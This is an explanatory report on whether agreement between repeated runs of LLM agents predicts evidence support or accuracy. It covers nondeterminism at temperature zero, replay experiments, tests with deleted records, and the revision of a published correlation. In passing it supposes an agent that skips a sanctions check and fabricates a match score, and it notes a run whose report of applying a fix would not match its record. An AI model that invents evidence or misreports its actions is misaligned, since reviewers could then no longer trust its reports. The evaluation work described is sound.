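Agreement with the most common answer is more stable in this example, averaging 0.91 for three runs and 0.90 for eight. It becomes sensitive to the number of runs when many results are possible. If an agent takes a different path every time, only one run matches whichever path is counted as the most common, so path agreement is 1/3 with three runs and 1/8 with eight.

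The table above mixes results from three runs per case with results from eight, which favours Claude Sonnet 4. Its tool order was still the least consistent in the table. However, the Claude runs used the provider's default temperature, while the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Granite runs requested a temperature of zero, so this result doesn't show that the model itself is less consistent.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

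A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, and software usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same output. In practice it often doesn't, and Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at zero.

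Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces nondeterminism mainly to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and to save time it may add numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. The order slightly affects the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from different text, and the outputs diverge.

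Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that the usual computation gives identical results whenever the batch is identical. It also found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a common explanation for differing results, plays no part in that computation.

To measure the effect, the company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". By exact match, agreement was only 7.8%, even though a single biography could support both versions of the birthplace. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were identical.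 The change also made the software slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Reusing stored computations can also make identical requests produce different outputs. Servers often store their computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them, which saves a lot of computation with agents because they resend the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse on 80 tool-use tasks at temperature zero, with requests sent one at a time so that batches could not vary. With reuse off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten configurations. Turning it on changed the output for between 36% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the configuration. Repeated runs with reuse on also differed from each other, because the server still held material from earlier requests. These figures count an output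 as changed if even one token differs, so they probably include much harmless rewording. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

Hardware also affects consistency. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that outputs at temperature zero varied between them. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 nearly removed the variation.

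A changed token matters more in an agent than in a chatbot. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent that could either look up an order or escalate the case. The two tool calls differ by only a few tokens but lead to different information and different next steps. Hydari and Iqbal also stress that temperature controls only how the software picks tokens, while databases and web pages may change between runs too. If the sanctions tool returns 0.42 on Monday and 0.93 on Tuesday, an agent that dismisses the alert on Monday and escalates it on Tuesday is inconsistent, but the evidence supports both decisions. To measure the agent's own variation, a tester has to keep the tools' data fixed.

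Some recent models don't let users set the temperature to zero. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.

### The July replays

On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 50 compliance alerts and 50 data-quality problems. All the cases were synthetic, and a tool always returned the same result for the same arguments, so any variation in the evidence began with the agents' calls. Khatchadourian dropped every group of three runs that contained an invalid record, which left 570 of the 600 runs. The table gives average agreement with the most common result:

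| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Full path: order, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Results alone | 54.3% | 56.9% |

Even when all three runs reached the same decision, their full paths differed in 66.7% of cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 68.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The gap between decision and path consistency is partly a result of how they are scored. Each task has only three possible decisions, so an agent choosing at random would average 63% agreement over three runs. There are so many possible paths that random ones would almost never match, so their agreement would be about 33%, the minimum. Decisions were still far more consistent than random choice would produce, while Claude Sonnet 5's full paths were not far above the minimum.

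An agent can also reach high decision agreement by giving nearly every case the same label, and its agreement would be perfect if it gave every case that label without examining any of them. In earlier runs, Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" on 49 of the 50 data-quality problems, although the provisional correct labels were much more varied.

The path an agent takes can change the evidence behind its decision. In case DQ-003, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated in all three runs but found the history of similar cases in only two. It searched for "value missing cusip ticker corporate_actions" in the first run and found nothing, then searched for "missing_cusip_ticker_lookup" in the other two. (A CUSIP is a code that identifies a security.) Agreement is 100% for the decision and for the order of tools, but 33% for the full path.

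The 33% overstates how much the evidence varied. The second and third runs made the same search and found the same history, but they count as different paths because the agent worded its reason for escalating differently each time. When full paths are compared, a reworded sentence counts as much as a missed piece of evidence. Comparing results is more useful for judging whether the evidence supports a claim, which is one reason to report results separately. Claude Sonnet 5's runs matched more often on the results alone (56.9%) than on the full path (45.0%), since different calls sometimes returned the same thing.

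Khatchadourian did not grade evidence support in these replays. But the replays show that a support score for one run can't be assumed to hold for the others, even when all the decisions agree. A grader could safely reuse a score only if both the results and the claims were the same.

Averages can hide such differences. In older records of Qwen 2.5 7B, decisions and tool orders both agreed 99.625% of the time, so the average gap between them was zero. In one case, all eight runs ended in the decision "auto-fix", but one stopped after validating the fix and never applied it. In another case, the tool orders matched but one decision differed, so the two gaps cancelled out. If the agent had reported applying the fix in every run of the first case, one of those reports would not have matched the record.

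Narrow tasks can produce much more stable paths. In a separate test, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each ran eight times on 50 cases that always required the same four lookups. One Qwen case was excluded because of formatting errors. In all the others, both models repeated the decision, the final text and the full path exactly. The low agreement in the July replays therefore doesn't generalise to every agent task.

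### The record-deletion test

All these scores rely on complete records. In September 2026, Khatchadourian tested what happens when records are incomplete. Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B each ran three times on eight small accounting cases, for a total of 48 runs. Half the cases required the agent to look up a ledger value, a statement value and the permitted difference between them. In the other half, the prompt already gave these values and the tools were optional. In every case, each model's three runs agreed on the decision and the full path.

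Khatchadourian then made two altered copies of each record, one without its first tool call and one without any tool calls. Agreement stayed at 100% in both sets because the records for each case had been identical before and the same calls were removed from all of them. Every altered record also passed a check for proper file formatting.

A check for required tools caught the deletions in only 24 of the 48 records, because the calls missing from the other 24 were optional. Comparing the records with a second log, which the software made as it executed each call, caught the deletions in all 48 and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. However, both logs came from the same program, so the comparison would miss a fault that affected both.

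Missing records are a serious problem for grading evidence support because the grader depends on them. Suppose a logging fault removes the sanctions result from all ten of the payment agent's records. The agent saw the score of 0.42 and correctly reported that it was below the threshold, but a grader with only the damaged records would find no support for the claim in any run. The agent would then look consistently unfaithful. Comparing the records would not reveal the fault because they all agree, so a tester needs to check that they are complete before grading support.

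The same 48 runs also contained a consistent error unrelated to missing records. The rules for one case required the agent to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. The difference was 2,000 cents, but Granite chose "investigate" all three times. Its decisions and paths agreed perfectly, so the mistake was visible only when its decision was compared with the rule.

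## Why the two might move together, and why they might not

The argument for treating agreement as a sign of evidence support has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Details that an agent fabricates vary between runs, because nothing fixes them.
2. Details that an agent takes from its evidence do not vary, because the evidence is the same each time.
3. A detail that recurs across runs therefore probably has support in the evidence.

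The conclusion that a repeated detail probably has support depends mostly on fabrications varying between runs. If the payment agent skipped the sanctions check and made up the same match score every time, a tester would learn nothing from the repetition. The premise about evidence supports the opposite inference, that a detail which changes between runs probably lacks support.

### Where the argument comes from

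The argument began with models that answer from memory. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates it with two unfinished sentences. A model has read a great deal about Lionel Messi, so it will probably continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and the model will probably pick a wrong one.

To test the idea, they had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. For each passage, the researchers drew 20 more samples and asked a language model whether each sample supported each sentence of the original, meaning only that the sample contained the same information. The scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels. GPT-3 had no documents to read, so this result concerns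 accuracy rather than faithfulness. When the researchers compared the passages with the opening paragraph of a reference article instead of the 20 samples, the correlation rose to 0.86.

A weakness of comparing samples is that the same answer can appear in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the samples by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, the score is:

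semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of samples in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. With ten samples, the score is 0 if all mean the same thing, 0.33 if nine agree and one differs, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of the question sets came with passages that contained the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld these passages because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. Their main test therefore also measured accuracy from memory, and it left out the situation that matters for a tool-using agent, where the model can read the evidence.

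They also limited their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They excluded errors that a model repeats because it learned them from faulty training data, so the method was never meant to catch consistent errors. People who use agreement as a general check may overlook this.

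### Do the premises hold for agents?

Fabrications may vary less in current models than they did in GPT-3. Developers usually finish a model with preference training, which steers it towards the kinds of answers that raters preferred. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of questions about common misconceptions. All ten fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions for the finished version of Qwen3-14B, but on only 1.0% for the base version, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Agreement cannot separate right answers from wrong ones on questions where all ten fall into one group. The rate was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model, so preference training doesn't always make answers as uniform as Qwen's.

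The choice of questions matters too. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that, on the same set of misconceptions, semantic entropy rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 58% of the time. Models repeat popular myths confidently, so the samples agree. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that such consistent errors do not become rarer as models grow.

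An agent may also repeat a fabrication because of its instructions. They are the same in every run and may include an example report with a plausible score. An agent that skips the sanctions check could copy that score in each of ten runs.

The premise that evidence fixes the details is more plausible. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) found that putting correct information in a model's prompt raised both its accuracy and its confidence. But an agent has to find its evidence first, and it may find different things each time. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) added a document search to models that answered questions from Wikipedia, then reworded the questions. Different wordings often retrieved different documents, especially for questions whose answers were unstable. An agent writes its own search queries,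 so this can happen even when the task's wording stays the same. In three runs of an identically worded task, Claude Sonnet 5 found the history of similar cases only twice.

### What agreement implies about support

Even if the tools return the same evidence every time, agreement and support are related in only one direction. Suppose the payment agent chooses between dismissing, investigating and escalating an alert, and the evidence supports only dismissal. Let s be the probability that a run ends in dismissal, and let a and b be the probabilities of the two unsupported verdicts, so a + b = 1 − s. If the runs are independent, the probability that two of them agree is:

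agreement = s² + a² + b²

For a given s, agreement is lowest when the two unsupported verdicts are equally likely, and highest when the agent only ever gives one of them.

| Probability of the supported verdict (s) | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.815 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.535 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.58 |
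| 0.1 | 0.415 | 0.82 |
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

At s = 0.9, two runs both dismiss with probability 0.81 and agree on an unsupported verdict with probability between 0.005 and 0.01. At s = 0.1, those probabilities are 0.01 and between 0.405 and 0.81. An agent that usually gives the supported verdict will therefore have a high agreement rate, but so can an agent that rarely gives it. If two runs agree 82% of the time, the agent may be giving the supported verdict nine times in ten or one time in ten. More runs would make the estimate of the agreement rate more precise but would not show which of these is true.

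Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If two runs agree only half the time, s is at most two thirds, so at least a third of the agent's verdicts lack support. A tester can reasonably treat disagreement as a warning in a task like this one.

The table also shows that improving an agent can make it less consistent. Suppose the agent always escalates the alert without support, and a developer changes its prompt so that in half of its runs it reads the score correctly and dismisses the alert. Support rises from 0 to 0.5, but agreement falls from 1 to 0.5, so a developer who measured only agreement would undo the change.

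*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this asymmetry for questions with one right answer. A model that spreads its probability over many answers cannot give the right one a high probability, but when a model concentrates on one answer, the chance that it is right depends on how good the model is on average.

How much their formula guarantees depends on the model. Suppose that on 80% of questions, a model gives at least 90% of its probability to a single answer. If the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the right answer, taken over all questions, is 82%, then at least 89% of those confident answers must be right. If the mean is 37%, the guarantee drops to at least 46%. To get a strong guarantee, a tester must already know that the model is accurate, which is usually what the tester is trying to find out. The same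 reasoning applies to evidence support if the evidence supports exactly one answer.

Tests of existing scores meant to detect hallucinations fit this view. Ganesh and colleagues tried four, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, on three sets of questions. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty likewise capture internal consistency rather than correctness.

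### When several outputs are supported

High support guarantees high agreement only if the evidence supports a single output. Suppose the evidence supports four outputs, and the agent gives each with probability 0.25. Every output is then supported, but two runs agree only 25% of the time, far less often than is possible for the agent with s = 0.1.

An agent can easily give inconsistent reasons for a decision even when the evidence supports each one. Suppose the payment agent dismisses the Orlin Trading alert in all ten runs but gives only one reason each time. In five runs it cites the low match score, and in the other five the payer's low risk rating. The evidence fully supports both reasons. But if a tester compares the reasons, only 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agree, a consistency score of 0.44.

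*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model correctly answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it again gives 18 correct answers, but six are acetaminophen and twelve are ibuprofen. A score based on agreement with acetaminophen falls from 0.9 to 0.3, although the model is right just as often.

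Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers to measure how the number of correct answers affects consistency. As that number rose from one to six, the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its consistency score fell from 51.3 to 35.9. Its score fell nearly three times as much as that of a model with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the correct answers and so alternate between them. These models answered from memory, but an agent that retrieves a longer list of facts could vary its answers for the same reason.

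The way answers are grouped can also create disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of a television service to "1 October 1998" in two samples and to "1998" in another. Their method put these answers in separate groups and predicted a confabulation, although the year alone was enough to match the reference answer.

Tomov and colleagues prove that when a question may have several right answers, no calculation based only on a model's distribution of answers, including any agreement score, can show whether the model is well informed. A model that splits its answers evenly between two drugs is right every time if both drugs work, but only half the time if one does. The answers look the same in both cases, so someone has to consult the evidence to tell them apart.

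### How a correlation can arise without a direct link

A study may still find that consistent agents have better-supported outputs, as Khatchadourian did with the correlation of 0.45. Several other factors could produce such a result even if agreement were no evidence of support in any particular case.

Task difficulty is probably the most common reason the two move together. If an alert requires one lookup that returns one clear number, most agents will report it correctly every time. If it requires combining ten long documents, they will make more mistakes and differ more between runs. A study that mixes the two kinds of alert will find a positive correlation, even if agreement between runs and support from the cited evidence are unrelated within each kind.

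Differences in general ability could also make consistency and faithfulness move together. A model that follows instructions well may both call the same tools each time and report their results correctly. But greater consistency doesn't always come with greater ability. Ding found that GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on difficult science questions, yet was slightly less accurate.

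If the support grader counts shared words, rigid templates can create a correlation between agreement and support scores, because such a grader can pass a false claim and fail a fair paraphrase. An agent that fills in the same faulty template every time could score high on both, while one that correctly paraphrases the evidence in different words each time could score low on both, even though its claims are better supported.

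A constant default answer can produce a correlation of either sign. Suppose one agent ignores the sanctions result and always reports "below threshold", while another reads the result but reports it the wrong way round in a random 20% of its runs. Their scores depend on the alerts that a tester gives them:

| Agent | Agreement between two runs | Support if 90% of scores are below the threshold | Support if 10% are below the threshold |
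|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports "below threshold" | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reads the score, 20% random errors | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The more consistent agent has better support when most alerts are harmless and much worse support when most are suspicious, though neither agent has changed. Real models also have default tendencies unrelated to content. In Ding's multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 15% of the time, although it was correct on a quarter of the questions. They still avoided it when Ding shuffled the options. A tendency like this can make runs agree without making the answer better.

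### A correlation that disappears within each model

The next table uses invented numbers to show how differences between models can produce a correlation that is absent within each model. Each cell gives agreement first and evidence support second.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.45 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.55 |
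| B | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.60 | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.70 |
| C | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.85 |

The three models' averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation between average agreement and average support is 1. The correlation is 0.60 when all twelve pairs of scores are pooled, and exactly 0 within each model. Model A, for example, has the same average support on the two tasks where its agreement is 0.50 as on the two where it is 0.70.

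The correlation could help a bank choose between these models, because the most consistent one also has the best-supported outputs. But once the bank had installed model C, it could not use agreement between runs to decide which outputs to review. Tasks 1 and 3 have the weakest support, yet model C's runs agree perfectly on task 3.

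## The reported correlation of 0.45 and its revisions

The first version of Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents*, in January 2026, reported a correlation of 0.45, which looked like direct evidence that consistent agents also give answers better supported by the evidence they cite. Later versions replaced it with a correlation between different quantities, then qualified the new correlation, and finally dropped both.

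| Version | Date | Data | Compared with consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 2026 | 51 configurations | Evidence support | 0.45 |
| Second | March 2026 | 21 configurations, 4,705 runs | Accuracy | −0.11 |
| Correction | July 2026 or later | Same as March | Accuracy | −0.11, kept only as a description |
| Current | September 2026 or later | 12 configurations, 2,957 runs | Nothing | None |

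### The January figure

In the January abstract, Khatchadourian presented the figure as a challenge to an assumed trade-off between reliability and capability, and wrote that models with consistent outputs "also tend to be more evidence-grounded". The study covered 74 configurations from 12 models and four providers, with 8 to 24 runs each at temperature zero. They fell into four tiers:

| Tier | Models | Configurations | Determinism | Faithfulness |
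|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek-R1 8B, Granite 3 8B run locally | 36 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Frontier | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 88.5% | 100.0% |
| Tier 2 | Llama 3.3 70B, Granite 3 8B on the watsonx cloud service | 20 | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| Tier 3 | GPT-OSS 120B | 6 | 9.7% | 71.9% |

Faithfulness falls as determinism falls, but it varies much less than the table suggests. Allowing for rounding, a tier can average 100% only if every configuration in it scored 100%. So 48 of the 74 configurations had the same faithfulness score, and every lower score came from Llama, GPT-OSS 120B or the cloud copy of Granite.

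The two scores also fall by different amounts between tiers. Between the frontier tier and Tier 2, determinism drops by 15 points and faithfulness by 25. Between Tier 2 and Tier 3, determinism drops by another 64 points and faithfulness by only 3.

Khatchadourian assigned the tiers by observed determinism, which is one of the two quantities in the correlation. Granite 3 8B is in Tier 1 when run locally and Tier 2 when run in the cloud, so the gap between those tiers partly reflects the provider.

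Of the 51 configurations used for the correlation, 38 scored high on both measures, five scored low on both, and eight scored high on one and low on the other. If the eight were evenly divided, the high and low labels alone would give a correlation of 0.46. If one of the five had instead scored high on the first measure, and another had scored high on the second, the correlation would have been 0.26. The result therefore depended on a few configurations. GPT-OSS 120B may have supplied most of the five, since it had six configurations in the full set and by far the lowest determinism.

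### Where the 51 configurations came from

A separate table in the paper gives average determinism by task, and its counts add up to 51:

| Task | Configurations | Average determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Writing SQL database queries | 20 | 92.7% |
| Summarization | 17 | 90.1% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 14 | 75.9% |

In a later version, Khatchadourian labelled these tasks "non-agentic" and described all 74 configurations as a baseline separate from the agent experiments. The 0.45 correlation therefore did not come from tool-using agents, although the paper's title and abstract are about them.

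The tasks resemble those in Khatchadourian's earlier work on variation in model outputs. According to IBM's *Research Papers*, a page about that project, the earlier study included 480 runs on SQL generation, question answering from retrieved documents, and summaries in a structured format. IBM's *Lab 7*, a tutorial based on *Replayable Financial Agents*, calls such tasks "single-turn" and presents the paper as extending the work to agents that take several steps.

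In a single-turn task, the model writes one reply to one prompt. It never decides what to look up, so it can't lose support by skipping a check or searching for the wrong phrase. SQL queries were the largest of the three groups, and it is also unclear what evidence support means for a query, which requests data and makes no claim about it.

The January version included a small test of agents on ten compliance alerts. GPT-OSS 20B, which had a perfect determinism score in Tier 1, scored 5% in this test when it ran without constraints and 40% in a "schema-first" design. A model's consistency on single-turn tasks was evidently a poor predictor of its consistency as an agent. The table with these results also gave scores for agents after redeployment, with faulty data and during a market shock, but these were projections.

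### The March figure measured something else

In March 2026, Khatchadourian published a second version with 4,705 agent runs. The agents reviewed compliance alerts, handled data-quality problems and checked proposed trades against portfolio limits. Across 21 configurations, the correlation was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.31.

The March figure relates determinism to accuracy, measured as the share of decisions that matched a label written for each case in advance, so it does not overturn the January result, even though 0.45 lies outside the March interval. Khatchadourian stated that the March version did not evaluate faithfulness, and attributed the January figure to reconstructed data and simulated aggregation by tier.

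Averaging scores by tier can create a strong correlation on its own. Giving each of the 74 January configurations its tier's average determinism and average faithfulness produces a correlation of 0.78 between the two. This calculation ignores differences within tiers, and its result depends heavily on which models are in each tier. The reported 0.45 is lower and covers only 51 configurations, so it did not come from exactly this calculation. Still, reconstructed or simulated scores cannot count as independent observations of those 51 configurations.

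The March data also had too few points to show much about accuracy. With 21 independent points, a correlation must be at least about 0.43 in either direction for the usual test to distinguish it from zero, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.45 nearly half the time. The March points were also not independent, because the same models and tasks appeared repeatedly.

The next table gives the results for the six tool-using models on two of the tasks.

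| Model | Alerts: unanimity | Alerts: accuracy | Data quality: unanimity | Data quality: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.0% | 38.0% | 94.0% | 42.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86.0% | 34.8% | 84.0% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.0% | 33.3% | 84.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.0% | 68.7% | 64.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 40.2% | Not included | Not included |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 52.0% | 94.0% | 34.7% |

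The correlation between unanimity and accuracy, calculated from these numbers, is −0.52 on the alerts and 0.47 on the data-quality problems. Neither value is reliable with only five or six models, but their opposite signs show that the pooled correlation of −0.11 is a poor guide to either task. The pooled value could result from no relation in either task or from opposite relations that partly cancel.

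### The model that kept choosing "investigate"

Qwen 2.5 7B is the clearest case in the March data of consistency without accuracy. It reached the same decision in all eight runs of every compliance alert, but that decision matched the authored label on only 19 of the 50 alerts (38%). Claude Opus 4's decisions varied between runs on more than a quarter of the alerts but matched the labels far more often.

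Qwen's decision was "investigate" on 76% of the alerts. Khatchadourian cautions that such a concentration doesn't establish why the model behaves this way, since it may also reflect the mix of cases.

The software also filled in "investigate" by default when it found no valid decision for a compliance alert, so it is unclear how much of the 76% came from Qwen itself. For data-quality problems, the default was "quarantine", which was also Claude Sonnet 4's usual answer.

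Always giving the same answer can also produce good accuracy. Under the labels originally reported for the data-quality task, "auto-fix" was the correct decision in 30 of the 50 cases. An agent that always chose it, without calling a tool to retrieve evidence, would have been perfectly consistent and scored 60%, more than any model in the table.

### Problems with the March data

In a later correction, Khatchadourian kept the figure of −0.11 but withdrew several conclusions drawn from it, including the claim that determinism and accuracy are independent. Failing to find a correlation does not show that none exists, especially when the interval is this wide.

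The correction also identified faults in the data. Seven of the 21 points came from the portfolio task, whose labels were inconsistent. For example, the task's authored cases included 21 trades that satisfied every constraint, but the reported labels marked 25 as approved. Two other points were based on only two alerts each.

Recalculating the correlation from the saved table of 21 configurations gave the same result. But when Khatchadourian loaded all the run logs from a copy of the project's files dated 6 March, they contained 5,339 records and produced 22 configurations. The selection that had led to 4,705 runs could not be reconstructed exactly, so the table could not be reproduced from the raw logs.

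Another headline number from January turned out to be impossible. The abstract had said that the largest models needed validation samples 3.7 times as large, based on this formula:

multiplier = 1 + variance of the drift rate ÷ 0.1

The drift rate is the share of runs whose output differed, so it lies between 0 and 1. The variance of such numbers, as the paper defined it, cannot exceed 0.25, so the multiplier cannot exceed 3.5. A multiplier of 3.7 would need a variance of 0.27. Khatchadourian withdrew the claim about sample sizes and did not replace the number. This error does not directly affect the correlation, but it is another reason to distrust the January calculations.

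### Why the surviving logs cannot settle the question

The current version omits the portfolio task and the pooled correlation, and keeps 2,957 runs from the other two tasks. Khatchadourian reports no evidence-support scores in this version because the logs do not contain enough evidence to grade.

The reason is a logging fault. When an agent's decisions differed between runs of a case, the software rewrote that case's logs and replaced the tool results with empty lists. Tool results were therefore more likely to be missing for inconsistent cases, which are needed to compare faithfulness with consistency.

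Suppose an agent reviews 100 alerts and reaches the same decision every time on 70 of them. The evidence supports 80% of its claims on those 70 alerts and 80% on the other 30, so consistency makes no difference. If the rewrite has emptied the tool results for all 30 inconsistent alerts, a grader will find nothing to support the claims there. Consistent alerts will then appear to have 80% support and inconsistent ones 0%, but only because of the missing records.

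Leaving out the damaged cases would not solve the problem. In this example, only consistent alerts would remain, with nothing to compare them to. The loss in the real logs was less complete, but it still depended on whether decisions differed. Khatchadourian concludes in *DFAH-Bench* that filtering the records would change what the study estimates, and excludes the records from that analysis.

The agent logs contain a field called "faithfulness_score", whose name could easily mislead someone who downloads them. According to the current version, the field records whether the decision matched an authored label, so it measures accuracy. Correlating it with determinism would repeat the March analysis under the name used in January. This does not show that the field produced the figure of 0.45, because the January correlation came from single-turn tasks and the field belongs to the agent logs.

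### The abstract that stayed online

In June 2026, three months after the March version, Khatchadourian's abstract on the website of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, still included the correlation of 0.45, the multiplier of 3.7, and the claim that consistent models tend to be more evidence-grounded. IBM describes the paper as accepted at an ICLR 2026 workshop on AI in finance.

A reader who found only that page could reasonably have thought the result was current. The abstract also did not indicate that the correlation came from single-turn tasks. It described "tool-using agents" and then gave the correlation without distinguishing the two sets of experiments. Anyone citing the figure should therefore check the paper's date and version, not just its title.

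### What the figure would show if it were sound

Even if the January scores had all been measured properly, a correlation of 0.45 would mean that a straight line based on determinism accounts for about 20% of the variance in faithfulness (0.45² = 0.2025). Using determinism to predict a configuration's faithfulness would reduce the typical error by only about 11% compared with guessing the average every time.

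The uncertainty would also be large. The usual formula for 51 independent observations gives a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly 0.20 to 0.65, which means determinism would account for between 4% and about 42% of the variance in faithfulness.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the configurations were not independent. Several used the same model, and each belonged to one of three tasks. If configurations of the same model were so alike that the study effectively had 12 observations, one per model, the interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.81. The true effective number is unknown, and 12 is only an illustration, but it shows that the interval around the same correlation could include zero.

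Even properly recorded scores would have come from the word-overlap rule, which can pass a claim that contradicts its source. The tasks and providers would also still have differed, and Khatchadourian had already named those differences as possible explanations.

If the figure had been sound, it could have helped someone choose between configurations for similar single-turn tasks, but not between individual answers. Applying it to agents would also have meant assuming that the relation holds when the model chooses its own evidence. The pilot gives little reason to assume this, because GPT-OSS 20B's consistency fell so much when it acted as an agent.

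Khatchadourian withdrew the January claim without refuting it. Consistency and evidence support may be positively related in tool-using agents, negatively related or unrelated. The −0.11 figure is not evidence for any of these, because it concerns accuracy. To find out, someone would have to record every tool result, including those from inconsistent runs, and grade the agents' claims against them. None of the later versions did this.

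## Repeated runs: does agreement predict correct answers?

No published study appears to have compared agreement between repeated runs of a tool-using agent with how well the retrieved evidence supports its claims, though a few come close. Most researchers who study repeated runs have instead tested whether agreement predicts accuracy.

### Studies that come close to a direct test

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran a deployed agent ten times on each of 739 questions about software products. A language model split the answers into claims and judged whether the retrieved documents supported them. The documents supported 82.9% of the agent's claims, compared with 95.7% for a simpler system that searched once before answering. Of all 33,255 pairs of agent runs on the same question, 8,092 (24%) gave different answers.

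They reported support and agreement separately, so the results don't show whether the questions with more agreement also had better-supported answers, though their data should be enough to find out. They gave no agreement figures for the simpler system, so the two systems can't be compared on this either. They also did not check the model's judgements against human ones.

Some of Gupta and colleagues' cases show why agreement and support need to be measured separately. When the agent had to explain what a development sandbox is, one run said that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and another said that they can, with caution. They found 185 pairs of runs that contradicted each other like this, even though both runs had made nearly the same searches or neither had made any. For a few questions, the agent retrieved nothing and answered from memory, so all ten answers could agree without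 any retrieved evidence to support them.

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) had a DeepSeek model answer 400 questions twice from the same retrieved documents. Its two answers differed in meaning 10.9% of the time. Ning and Li then enlarged the collection of documents and repeated the search. On 40 of the 400 questions, the model's two answers agreed within each collection but differed between the small collection and the large one. A tester who used only one collection would have found perfect agreement on those questions. Ning and Li did not grade whether the documents supported the answers, and they may well have supported both.

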